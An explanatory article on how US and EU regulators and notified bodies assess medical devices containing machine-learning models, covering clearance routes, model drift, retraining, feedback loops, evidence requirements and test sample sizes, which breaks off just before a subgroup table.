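# How regulators and notified bodies assess machine learning inside medical devices and machinery

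## What does approval mean for a product that contains machine learning?

The law in most countries requires a manufacturer to show that a medical device is safe before selling it, and EU law requires the same of machines such as presses and robots. More and more of these products contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. In the EU, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before sale is called conformity assessment. The manufacturer of a low-risk product carries it out alone. For riskier products, a notified body must also take part. This is an organisation, often private, that a member state has designated for the work. In the United States, a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices itself. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use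 artificial intelligence (AI), the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

GE HealthCare, an American maker of medical scanners, sells one such product, the Critical Care Suite, a set of image-analysis programs that can run on the company's mobile X-ray machines. The first version, from 2019, looks for a collapsed lung and flags suspected cases so that the radiologist opens those images first. Even an X-ray marked urgent can wait up to eight hours for a radiologist, according to *FDA Clears GE Healthcare's Critical Care Suite Chest X-ray AI* (2019), an announcement from UCSF, the Californian university that helped to build the software. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a further program for the suite, which finds a feeding tube in the X-ray, marks its tip and outlines the airways and the diaphragm. Staff can then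 see whether the tube leads towards the stomach or has entered the lungs by mistake.

### How a company builds and tests the learned component

Each program is built around a model, a mathematical function that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a result, such as a score for how likely a collapsed lung is. The result for a given image depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, software repeatedly runs the model on images for which doctors have supplied the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, without anyone writing down what a collapsed lung looks like.

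Developers need three separate collections of images. They fit the weights on the training data. They use the tuning data to choose between candidate models and to set the score above which the software raises a flag. They hold back the test data until the end, since a model can do very well on images used to develop it and badly on new ones. For the feeding-tube model, GE used more than 12,000 images from 15 sources in the United States, Canada, the EU and India for development, and another 954 images from five sites in North America and the United Kingdom for the test. Five expert annotators read each test image twice to establish the correct answer. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning data "validation data", while device makers tend to use "validation" for the final check. For example, GE split the images for a 2023 version of its collapsed-lung detector into training, verification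 and validation sets, and Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* shows that the final study with doctors drew on the validation set.

Sensitivity and specificity summarize most such tests. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. GE tested the 2019 model on 804 chest X-rays and got a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 93.5%, according to *Critical Care Suite*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA file. The first column of figures below converts those percentages back into numbers of patients. The second applies them to a hospital where 4% of patients have a collapsed lung.

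| | Test set of 804 images | 1,000 patients, 4% with a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| With a collapsed lung | 376 | 40 |
| – flagged | 317 | 34 |
| – missed | 59 | 6 |
| Without a collapsed lung | 428 | 960 |
| – false alarms | 28 | 62 |
| Share of flags that are right | 92% | 35% |

The model is the same in both columns, but its test results also depend on the patients. Most flags were right in the test set because nearly half the patients had a collapsed lung. Where the condition is rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. GE Healthcare puts the share of correct flags at 35% to 70% for hospitals where 4% to 15% of patients have the condition. Sensitivity can also change with the kind of case. The model caught 96.3% of the large collapses and 75% of the small ones, so a hospital that sees mostly small ones will probably see sensitivity below 84.3%.

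### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most devices with AI are in class II and take the route known as 510(k), after a section of the US device law. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

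GE's predicate in 2019 was HealthPNX, a program from Zebra Medical Vision. Both products looked for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and flagged images in the radiologist's work list. HealthPNX ran in the cloud, with a delay of about 22 seconds, while GE's software could run on the X-ray machine. HealthPNX had a sensitivity of 93%, almost nine percentage points higher than GE's, at about the same specificity. GE could still claim equivalence because the performance requirement for this type of product was an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a collapsed lung than to a randomly chosen image without one. GE's model reached 0.961 and HealthPNX 0.983.

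So "equivalent" meant that both products met the same standard, not that they were equally accurate. It is hard to tell whether GE's model was worse, because the two companies used different test images. The file doesn't break down HealthPNX's results by size of collapse, so GE's images may have included more of the small, difficult collapses.

If a novel device of low or moderate risk has no suitable predicate, its manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then judges the device on its own merits and, if it grants the request, creates a new category that later products can use for comparison. Class II categories usually come with special controls, which are requirements written for that type of product. For software like GE's 2019 version, these include a test protocol fixed in advance, enough test cases from important patient groups, and a label that names the situations in which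 the software may fail.

Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Strictly speaking, only these devices are "FDA approved". A 510(k) device is "cleared", though people commonly use "approval" for all three routes, as does much of the writing on the subject.

The feeding-tube model also went through 510(k), with GE's earlier program for breathing tubes as the predicate. The FDA received the file on 30 October 2025 and cleared the product on 14 April 2026. On the test images, the model detected tubes with a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 97.5%. For the small side opening that some tubes have, specificity fell to 85.9%. GE wrote the public summary of these results. It gives the average score for how well the model traces the tube as 0.911, which is outside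 the stated confidence interval of 0.912 to 0.921, presumably because of a misprint.

### CE marking and the notified body

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE marking, with which the manufacturer declares that the device meets EU law. The manufacturer applies the marking even when a notified body has checked the device. The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. It covers both software and hardware and sets four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). A device's class depends on its inherent risks and its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in sales material. A company that claims more for its software may therefore move it into a higher class without changing the code.

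For most class I devices, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation (the file covering the design, risks and evidence), signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. A notified body checks only particular aspects of a few class I products, such as the sterility of those sold sterile, but it must be involved for devices in class IIa and above. Diagnostic software can be in a higher class than IIa. AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software* reports that Median Technologies' eyonis LCS, which looks for signs of lung cancer in CT scans, is in class IIb. The FDA had already cleared the same product through 510(k).

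Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process (including Pre-application, Application and Post Application phases)* (2026), a paper from the notified bodies' European association, describes what happens next. The manufacturer asks for a quotation, applies and signs a contract. Auditors then visit its premises to examine the quality management system, meaning the documented processes for designing, testing and changing products and handling complaints. Other experts, who may include a clinician, a statistician and a software specialist, read the technical documentation. The manufacturer must deal with any failings they find. Staff who took no part in the assessment then do a final review, and the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. After that, it audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

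Whether the experts read a device's file depends on its class. They assess the file of every class III device and of most class IIb implants. For other class IIb devices and for class IIa, they assess at least one representative device from each group and sample more in later years. A company with several similar class IIa programs can therefore hold a valid certificate even though no outside expert has yet read the file for one of them. Approval of such products depends heavily on the audit of the company's processes.

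National authorities designate notified bodies after an assessment involving experts from other European countries (European Commission, *Notified bodies*). The Commission lists the bodies in the public NANDO database. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 for medical devices and laboratory diagnostics combined. Fees from manufacturers fund the bodies, and a manufacturer may choose any body designated for its type of device.

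Manufacturers choose and pay the notified bodies that examine them, an obvious weakness that a good part of the law tries to contain. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once and must disclose earlier refusals. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a joint committee of the member states, explains in *Questions and answers* (2025) that assessors' pay may not depend on results, even indirectly through bonuses. Assessors generally may not assess a former employer for three years, and a notified body may tell a client what the law requires but not how to comply. These rules don't stop a body from attracting clients by being quick or undemanding.

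Official evidence of differences between notified bodies concerns speed and cost more than rigour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) is based on the finding that their practices "diverge significantly" in quotations, timelines and renewals. It sets maximum times of 30 days to review the application and sign the contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the file review and 20 for the decision. The audit and file review normally run in parallel, so the total is about 170 days, not counting pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. The limits take effect on 25 February 2027, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*. Machines also carry the CE marking, and some high-risk kinds need an outside assessment under a new regulation that applies from 20 January 2027, according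 to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*.

The MDR's requirements are broad. For example, they oblige a manufacturer to control risks but do not specify which tests would prove it has done so. Much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a device that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means assessors presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use another method, but Team-NB notes that the notified body may then ask them to justify it. Some standards are used in both the EU and the US. The FDA's rules on quality management, for instance, now incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Where standards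 do not cover something because experts have not yet agreed on how to test it, each manufacturer has to argue its own case.

### Why a learned component fits this system badly

Under both systems, assessors judge the particular version of a product that was documented and tested. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's scheme as an evaluation "at a point in time", with the expectation that the device will then stay largely the same. GE's feeding-tube model meets that expectation because its intended use covers only "nonadaptive" machine learning. The model is locked, so it gives the same output for the same image until the company releases a new version. According to the FDA's database, the model was cleared without a predetermined change control plan, which is a list of future changes that the agency approves along with the product. If GE wants to change the model, it must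 use FDA guidance to determine whether the change needs a new 510(k), and it must review and document the change either way.

This causes little trouble with a valve or a pump, because a redesign is slow and expensive anyway. A model is easy to retrain, because the company already has the training software and needs only more images and some computing time. There are also good reasons to retrain, such as a new type of scanner or a group of patients on whom the model does poorly. But the ease of retraining does not shorten the review. Under the EU's new limits, a notified body may take 30 days to decide whether a planned change needs further assessment and another 90 to complete that assessment.

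The second difficulty is that nobody can say in words what a retrained model will do differently. When a programmer changes a rule in ordinary software, an assessor can compare the old and new lines and work out which patients the change affects. Retraining can shift all of the weights a little, and the assessor can learn almost nothing from reading them, so the evidence has to come from running the new version on test images. Even then, the totals can hide changes. A retrained version of GE's 2019 model could again find 317 of the 376 collapsed lungs, and so have the same sensitivity, but miss a different 59 patients.

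## How can a product's behaviour change after approval?

A manufacturer can leave a model unchanged for the life of the product, retrain it every year or two, tune it to one hospital or patient, or have software update it from new data during use. Regulators often class models as either locked, like GE's feeding-tube detector, or continuously learning. Because a continuously learning model keeps changing, its output for a given input may come to differ from the one the FDA originally cleared, as the agency pointed out in a 2019 discussion paper.

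The two classes are really the ends of a range. FDA slides in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) put occasional updates by people at one end and frequent updates by computers at the other. But a change can be automatic and rare, or manual and frequent, and the agency now asks about these things separately. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it asks manufacturers to state:

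- whether software makes the change automatically, or a person has to do, review or decide something
- whether the change is global (the same on every device sold) or local (fitted to one hospital or patient)
- how often they expect to make changes, from once a year or less to continuously.

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025 and kept the three axes, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The IMDRF, an international group of regulators, uses the same axes in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

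The terms for these changes are imprecise. The FDA uses "continuous learning" for any change to a model that software makes automatically, however rarely, and it describes a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked. A model that retrains itself once a year would therefore be both continuously learning and primarily locked. The IMDRF calls a change manual if it involves a step by the manufacturer, the hospital or even the patient, so a patient tapping "accept" may be enough. An assessor cannot tell from these labels whether anyone competent tested the new version before it reached patients.

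COCIR's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), a paper from a European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, gives examples from the middle of the range. In one, a hospital starts recording two more blood measurements and, following the manufacturer's protocol, retrains its own copy of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In another, software for Parkinson's disease adjusts the dose of a drug as it gathers data on the patient's symptoms. The table below compares these with GE's feeding-tube detector and an invented product.

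| Product | Who or what makes the change | Where it applies | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE's feeding-tube detector | The manufacturer | Every device | Only with a new version |
| Sepsis model with new blood measurements | Hospital staff, under the manufacturer's protocol | One hospital | Occasionally |
| Parkinson's dosing software | Software | One patient | Continuously |
| Invented triage model that learns from all its hospitals | Software | Every device | Every night |

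The products in the third and last rows are both "continuously learning", but a mistake in the third would affect one patient, while a mistake in the last would reach every hospital by morning. COCIR, whose members sell this sort of technology, interprets the MDR as already allowing products to change themselves within limits set before the conformity assessment, though notified bodies have been wary of self-learning devices.

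### Does an insulin pump learn?

The American company Beta Bionics sells the iLet, a system that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The software starts with only the user's body weight. Every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor and calculates a dose. Three controllers run in parallel. One adapts the steady background supply of insulin to the user's needs, one adds corrections, and one doses for meals, which the user announces as usual in size, larger or smaller. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) calls the method "autonomous lifelong learning", and the FDA wrote that the algorithm "learns over time".

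The FDA cleared the software through 510(k) in May 2023, with evidence from a trial of 440 people, according to the copy of the file that Innolitics published. The software received a further clearance that September, and its entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised change control plan. So the agency apparently treats the adaptation as part of the cleared product rather than as a series of changes to it.

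Two equations make this easier to think about:

dose = f(reading, settings)

new settings = u(reading, old settings)

Here f is the rule for calculating a dose and u is the rule for updating the user's settings. Only the settings change; both rules stay fixed. Two people with the same glucose reading can therefore get different doses, but the same complete history always produces the same dose. A locked model gives the same output for the same input, so whether the iLet is locked depends on whether "input" means the latest reading or the whole history.

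The same equations also describe a neural network that retrains itself every night. The settings are then the full set of weights, and u is the training program, which can be just as fixed. The two products differ in how much u can change. If there are only a few settings with hard limits, an assessor can test them across their whole range, and a trial can run the update rule on hundreds of real patients, but nobody can test every combination that millions of weights might reach.

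Much older products also adapt. COCIR notes that CT scanners recalibrate themselves as their parts wear, and that some sleep apnoea machines raise the air pressure during the night until breathing returns to normal. A product's behaviour can also change while its model stays locked. COCIR gives the example of a program that screens for tuberculosis at airports and lets staff adjust the threshold for flagging a possible case. Lowering the threshold makes the same model catch more cases but also raise more false alarms.

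Retraining a model can change it, even when the aim is to reproduce it exactly. Scottish researchers developed SPARRA version 4, which scores people's risk of an emergency hospital admission, in a secure computing environment. They could not take the trained model out because it might leak patient data, so developers had to retrain it elsewhere before the public health service deployed it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that the developers could not replicate the original training exactly, and that they checked the new model by comparing its accuracy and calibration with the original's.

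### How a locked model goes wrong

The patients, scanners and disease definitions a locked model encounters can change even though its weights do not. *Validation is not enough* makes the general point that tests before release estimate performance under conditions like those of the test, which hospitals rarely preserve. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, set out the view of an expert group at the UK's device regulator, the MHRA. They divide drift into three types. In their notation, X is the model's input, y is the outcome being predicted, and P is probability.

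| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | An update to a scanner alters the brightness of its images |
| Target drift | P(y), how common the outcome is | A pandemic raises the rate of pneumonia |
| Concept drift | P(y given X), the outcome that goes with a given input | A new blood-sugar threshold changes who counts as diabetic |

Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening model in which a small software update to the mammography machines changed the images. After the update, the share of women the model would have recalled for further tests tripled. The model itself had not changed, so a regulator that reviewed every change to it would have missed the problem. The model needed new decision thresholds to match the machines' new software, but its weights did not need to change.

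As with GE's collapsed-lung detector, flags are less often right where the condition is rarer, and prevalence can fall after a hospital has started to use a product. Suppose that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that 10% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the flags are right. If prevalence falls to 2%, the software flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Now only 18 of the 116 flags are right, or about 15%. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the general formula is:

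share of flags that are right = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The model's weights, sensitivity and specificity have not changed. But staff now have to follow up more than six flags on average to find one real case, up from two, and they may start to ignore the flags. This can happen without any change in the population's health, for instance if a hospital starts to use an emergency-room tool for routine screening. However, the absence of a flag becomes more reliable, because the share of unflagged patients who are ill falls from 10 in 820 to 2 in 884.

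The example is target drift because P(y) fell. It also fits the definition of concept drift, because the chance that a flagged patient is ill fell too. The three types can therefore overlap. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in performance is not enough to identify which type caused it.

How much drift matters also depends on how a hospital uses the output. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on the next six years of data without updating it. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, averaged 0.875 over those six years, slightly better than the 0.860 on the training data. But its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose to 7.42, from 0.04 on the training data, where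 an error near zero is expected. The model still ranked patients well by their likelihood of needing a bed, but it had become much worse at predicting how many beds to prepare.

In the same simulation, retraining helped, but doing it every three months instead of every six did not raise the average AUC further (0.892 versus 0.893). *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested another emergency department model, for children, and found larger relative gains in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The gap between them averaged about 5 percentage points without updates and about 3 with weekly retraining.

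The evidence does not show that every model decays and needs regular retraining. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a well-known study by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that these came from several fields and do not give a failure rate for pathology tools. It advises finding the cause before retraining. The mammography case supports this advice, since new thresholds were enough there.

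### What continuous learning adds

A model that continues training only on recent data can get worse at cases it used to handle, because nothing in the training procedure preserves its earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a hospital buys new X-ray machines and its collapsed-lung detector then learns only from their images. The detector may improve on those images but get worse on images from an old portable machine that the hospital still uses occasionally. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the training data and repeating the old tests before each release. In a product that updates itself, software has to run those tests and block any version that fails.

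Learning also requires correct answers, known as labels, and a product in use rarely gets them quickly. If a model predicts whether someone will develop diabetes within five years, a "no" takes five years to confirm. Until then, the model can learn from early diagnoses, which are not typical, or from some substitute for the real outcome. Hospitals can also use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, but Rotalinti and colleagues note that one such tool, the CheXpert labeller, assigns "No Finding" inconsistently when a report is ambiguous. For its feeding-tube test, GE had five experts read each image twice, but a continuously learning product would have to learn from most of its labels without checking them for errors.

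*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct degradation, covers test-time adaptation, one of the methods that avoid the wait. Software adjusts the model to the data arriving during use, usually without labels. Without labels, it is hard to tell whether an adjustment improved the model.

A model's advice can change the data it later learns from. For example, a model might flag 100 patients whose readings imply a 40% risk of death. Doctors treat them early, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now connect those readings with a 20% risk. A model retrained on these records will give similar patients a lower score, perhaps too low for a flag. If doctors then skip the early treatment, 40 of the next 100 such patients will die.

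Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such loops using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked, and compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. In the first scenario, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% in specificity after a single retraining. In another, the model for death lost 8% to 15% in specificity when it was developed after the hospital had started using a model for acute kidney injury. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

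These ranges are wide and depend on assumptions about doctors' compliance and the effect of treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, so it is weak evidence about image analysis. Some of the apparent loss may be due to successful treatment, since a patient whom the treatment saves looks like a false alarm in the records. Still, the mechanism is hard to dispute, and one retraining was enough to trigger it. A manufacturer who retrains a locked model by hand, using records from hospitals where the product is in use, has the same problem. The main difference with automatic updates is that there is no pause in which someone might notice the problem.

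Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients whom predictions have affected, so that developers can at least account for the treatment. The Scottish developers faced this problem because family doctors could already see version 3 of the SPARRA score and might act on it to prevent admissions, so a patient's later record could partly reflect the old score.

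### Is it safer to freeze the model?

Eight months after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, challenged how the FDA had framed the choice between authorising only the version of a model found safe and effective and letting the model go on learning. This choice is the "update problem". Freezing the model prevents unplanned changes to the weights but leaves it exposed to drift. Letting it adapt may help it keep up with new conditions, but a small, unnoticed update can cause serious mistakes. Either kind of model can also be unstable, so that a small difference between two patients produces a large difference in the output.

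Babic and colleagues concluded that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the central risks, and that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring of how products work in different and changing settings. A follow-up paper, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020), extended the argument from the product to the people and procedures around it.

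Regulators have since offered a compromise. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA said it would consider plans for automatic changes, but noted their added complexity and suggested that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go. The MHRA's expert group moved closer to the view of Babic and colleagues. It treats drift as a normal part of a product's life and proposes to judge each case by its speed, size, cause and impact.

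Babic and colleagues were right that locking a model does not keep it safe, as the mammography case shows. But the distinction between locked and continuously learning models is more useful than they allowed, because if a locked model harms a patient, an investigator can rerun the same version on the same data. With a continuously learning model, that is possible only if the manufacturer saved every version. The alternative Babic and colleagues propose also depends on noticing failures soon enough to act, and the MHRA's group still lists reliable detection of drift, when labels are few or outcomes arrive late, as an unsolved problem.

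## What evidence must support the version that is first approved?

Manufacturers and regulators compare later versions of a device with the first approved one, so weak evidence for that version weakens the later comparisons. Two documents set out in detail what assessors look for. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a questionnaire from the European association of notified bodies and its German counterpart. They adopted it in November 2024, and Team-NB's *Position Paper list* (2026) shows version 1.1, dated December 2024, as still active on 30 June 2026. The other is the US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), guidance on what to submit for a device with AI. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that this guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made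 finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months.

Neither document is binding, but both describe what reviewers consider good practice, and a manufacturer who does something else should expect to explain why.

### Why the questionnaire is about processes

Team-NB and IG-NB ask about the manufacturer's processes and set no specific requirements for the product. They reason that a device with AI can be safe only if the manufacturer controls every phase of its life, from the first data collection to withdrawal from the market. For example, they ask whether the manufacturer states how many records it used and justifies why that number is sufficient, but they don't specify a number.

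Asking about a manufacturer's processes is useful because some serious mistakes improve the test results. If test images leak into the training data, or a developer drops difficult cases without reporting it, measured sensitivity goes up. An assessor who sees only the final figure has no reason to be suspicious. Questions about processes also suit any product, whether it reads X-rays or doses insulin, and the answers remain useful when the manufacturer retrains the model. The drawback is that a company can have a documented procedure for everything and still produce a poor model.

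The FDA puts more weight on results, and in a 510(k) review it generally does not assess whether the company's quality system complies with the rules. But its draft covers many of the same topics as the European questionnaire, because quality system records can also serve as evidence about the product.

### Intended purpose and risk

Assessors need the intended purpose first because it determines which patients, users and conditions the tests must cover. Team-NB and IG-NB ask which patients and parts of the body the product is for, which tasks the AI performs, and what the workplace is like, including stress and shift work. The FDA also asks how much the software automates compared with current practice, and which settings a hospital can change, such as the threshold for an alert.

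A manufacturer can make the rest of the file easier to prepare by narrowing the device's intended purpose. If a model does badly on children, the manufacturer can exclude them instead of collecting more of their images. CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a specification on machine-learning risks that the European standards body put to a vote, explicitly allows this. Such a restriction protects children only if hospitals read and follow it, so the two associations also ask about the risks of using the device on patients outside the intended group.

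The risk analysis follows ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management in medical devices, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer lists the ways the device could cause harm, estimates each risk, reduces those that are too high and then weighs what remains against the benefits. To reduce a risk, it should try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. The standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer sets those criteria, and an assessor can challenge them.

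The specification in CEN's draft is ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2026) published in June. It explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning but adds no requirements, and it doesn't cover large language models or generative AI. In the draft, CEN advises manufacturers to judge a risk by severity alone if nobody can estimate the probability of harm. For a collapsed-lung detector like GE's, the test measures the share of cases the model misses, but not how often a miss delays treatment or how often a delay injures someone. Without those two figures, the company should treat the risk as serious because the possible injury is serious. CEN also wants the final risk assessment to include "silent" failures, which the software does not report to the user.

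Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the manufacturer compared the AI with methods that do not use AI, and whether the extra benefit justifies any extra risk. They also ask about predictions that change the outcome they predict, a feedback loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated with intensive-care data. The associations suggest watching for shifts in the data and, where necessary, keeping a control group that the predictions do not affect.

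### Where the data and the labels come from

The FDA asks the manufacturer to name every clinical site that supplied data and to give the collection dates, the equipment used and the characteristics of the patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for the clinical test. It accepts data from abroad, but the manufacturer has to explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask the manufacturer to justify why its data represent the target population, where appropriate by comparing them with official statistics, registries and the scientific literature.

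Regulators ask about the sources of data partly because a model can get the right answer from an irrelevant clue. If every patient with a disease was scanned on the same machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. The FDA gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, that include a ruler. If the melanoma photographs in the test also include rulers, a model that relies on the ruler will pass and then fail on patients whose photographs don't have one.

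The labels need as much scrutiny as the images. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the best available version of the truth, which for an X-ray is often the verdict of several experts. The agency wants to know how many experts there were, their qualifications, what information they could see, how often they disagreed and how the company settled the disagreements. It recommends that the experts work independently. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask how the manufacturer checks that its labellers remain able and willing to do the job.

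Small labelling errors can greatly distort a model's measured sensitivity when a disease is rare, so rarer diseases need a more accurate reference standard. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 patients are ill and that the experts mislabel 5% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. They label 190 patients as ill, of whom 95 are ill and 95 are healthy. A perfect model would flag only the 95 of them who are ill, so its measured sensitivity would be 50%. If half of the 2,000 patients were ill, the same error rates would result in a measured sensitivity of 95%.

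Standards offer little guidance here. In the November 2024 text of the questionnaire, five of the eight questions on labelling cite no law or standard. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a specification from the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, has since set out how a quality system should manage data. It complements the questionnaire by covering the organisation's procedures, but it does not specify how many experts are enough.

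### Keeping the test data separate

A test shows how a model will perform on new patients only if the test patients are new to the model. The weakest way to separate training and test data is to ensure that no image appears in both. A patient with three X-rays could still appear in both sets, and the model may recognise that patient's pacemaker or old fracture. Separating the data by patient prevents this, but both groups may still come from one hospital, with the same scanners and practices. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from sites that did not supply development data.

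Developers must also have no access to the test data. The FDA asks for a description of the controls that keep it from them, and Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the manufacturer documents that no test data went into training or tuning. A developer who sees the test results and then adjusts the model has used the test set for tuning, even if the model was never trained on it. The same problem can build up slowly if a company reuses one test set for many versions.

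According to CEN, the manufacturer should set the acceptance criteria (the results a version must reach for release) at the start of development, because otherwise the test results could influence the criteria. For the same reason, the FDA wants the study protocol and statistical plan finished before the study begins. It also asks about any difference between the version the company tested and the version it will sell.

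The file then has to explain how the company built the model. The FDA wants enough detail for a competent practitioner to produce an equivalent model, including the architecture, the training method and the choice of thresholds. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how the company limited overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. They also ask why the company did not choose a simpler, more interpretable model, and whether it can reproduce its test results. Reproducing test results is less demanding than reproducing the training, which the developers of the Scottish SPARRA score could not do exactly.

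Following IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, helps make such records reliable. BSI's *Medical device software* describes it as a common framework of processes, activities and tasks for developing and maintaining software. A company that follows it can show which version of each component went into the product, including third-party software libraries, and how it tested and released them. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for models.

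The current edition of IEC 62304 dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The second edition was still a committee draft in spring 2026, according to IEC's *Health software*. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three software safety classes with two levels.

### How good is good enough?

None of these standards sets an acceptance threshold for a learned component. Team-NB and IG-NB expect the manufacturer to derive measurable criteria from the intended purpose and the state of the art. Six of their eleven questions on evaluating a model cite no standard, including the one about how the manufacturer determined the boundaries of safe operation. Other standards they cite describe how to measure a classifier's performance, but not what figure it should reach.

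The performance required should depend on how the program is used. A program that moves urgent X-rays up a list can miss some, because a radiologist will still read them all, but such misses aren't acceptable in a program that decides which X-rays no radiologist needs to see. The FDA has set figures for particular types of product, such as an AUC above 0.95 for software like GE's collapsed-lung detector. For other products, the manufacturer proposes a target and justifies it from the literature or earlier studies. Because the manufacturer may already know roughly how well its model performs, the assessor has to check whether the target is based on what patients need or on what the model can do.

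The FDA wants a diagnostic device compared with a clinician, another device or the standard of care on the same patients, because one set of patients may be harder to diagnose than another. GE's 2019 file did not include such a comparison with HealthPNX.

Manufacturers can also make a product look better by leaving cases out of the results. Some products reject poor-quality images before the model analyzes them. Suppose a skin-cancer app receives photographs of 100 cancers, rejects 20 and detects 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 95% if the company ignores the rejected images and 76% if it counts them as misses. The FDA recommends the second, worst-case calculation because the rejected photographs may be the difficult ones.

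### How many patients does a test need?

Chance affects every test result, so the required number of patients depends on how precise the answer has to be. The usual approximation is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The number of patients with the disease that a test needs is n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the test needs 139 patients with the disease, since 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² is 138.3.

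If 5% of patients have the disease, a study that enrolls every patient in turn needs about 2,780 people to expect 139 cases, and it has only about an even chance of finding that many. To be 95% sure of reaching 139, the company should plan to enroll roughly 3,200. Specificity is much easier to measure because almost all of these patients are healthy. If 2,641 of the 2,780 are healthy, the margin of error for a specificity of 90% is about 1 percentage point.

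A study can estimate sensitivity to within 5 points and still fail to show that the product meets its target. Suppose sensitivity must exceed 85%. The FDA typically requires the whole 95% confidence interval, not just the measured figure, to be above the target. With 139 cases, a model whose true sensitivity is 90% would fail this test about half the time by chance. The study needs about 363 cases for an 80% chance of passing.

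Claims about subgroups increase the required sample size much faster. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 90% and the same 5% prevalence in every group.

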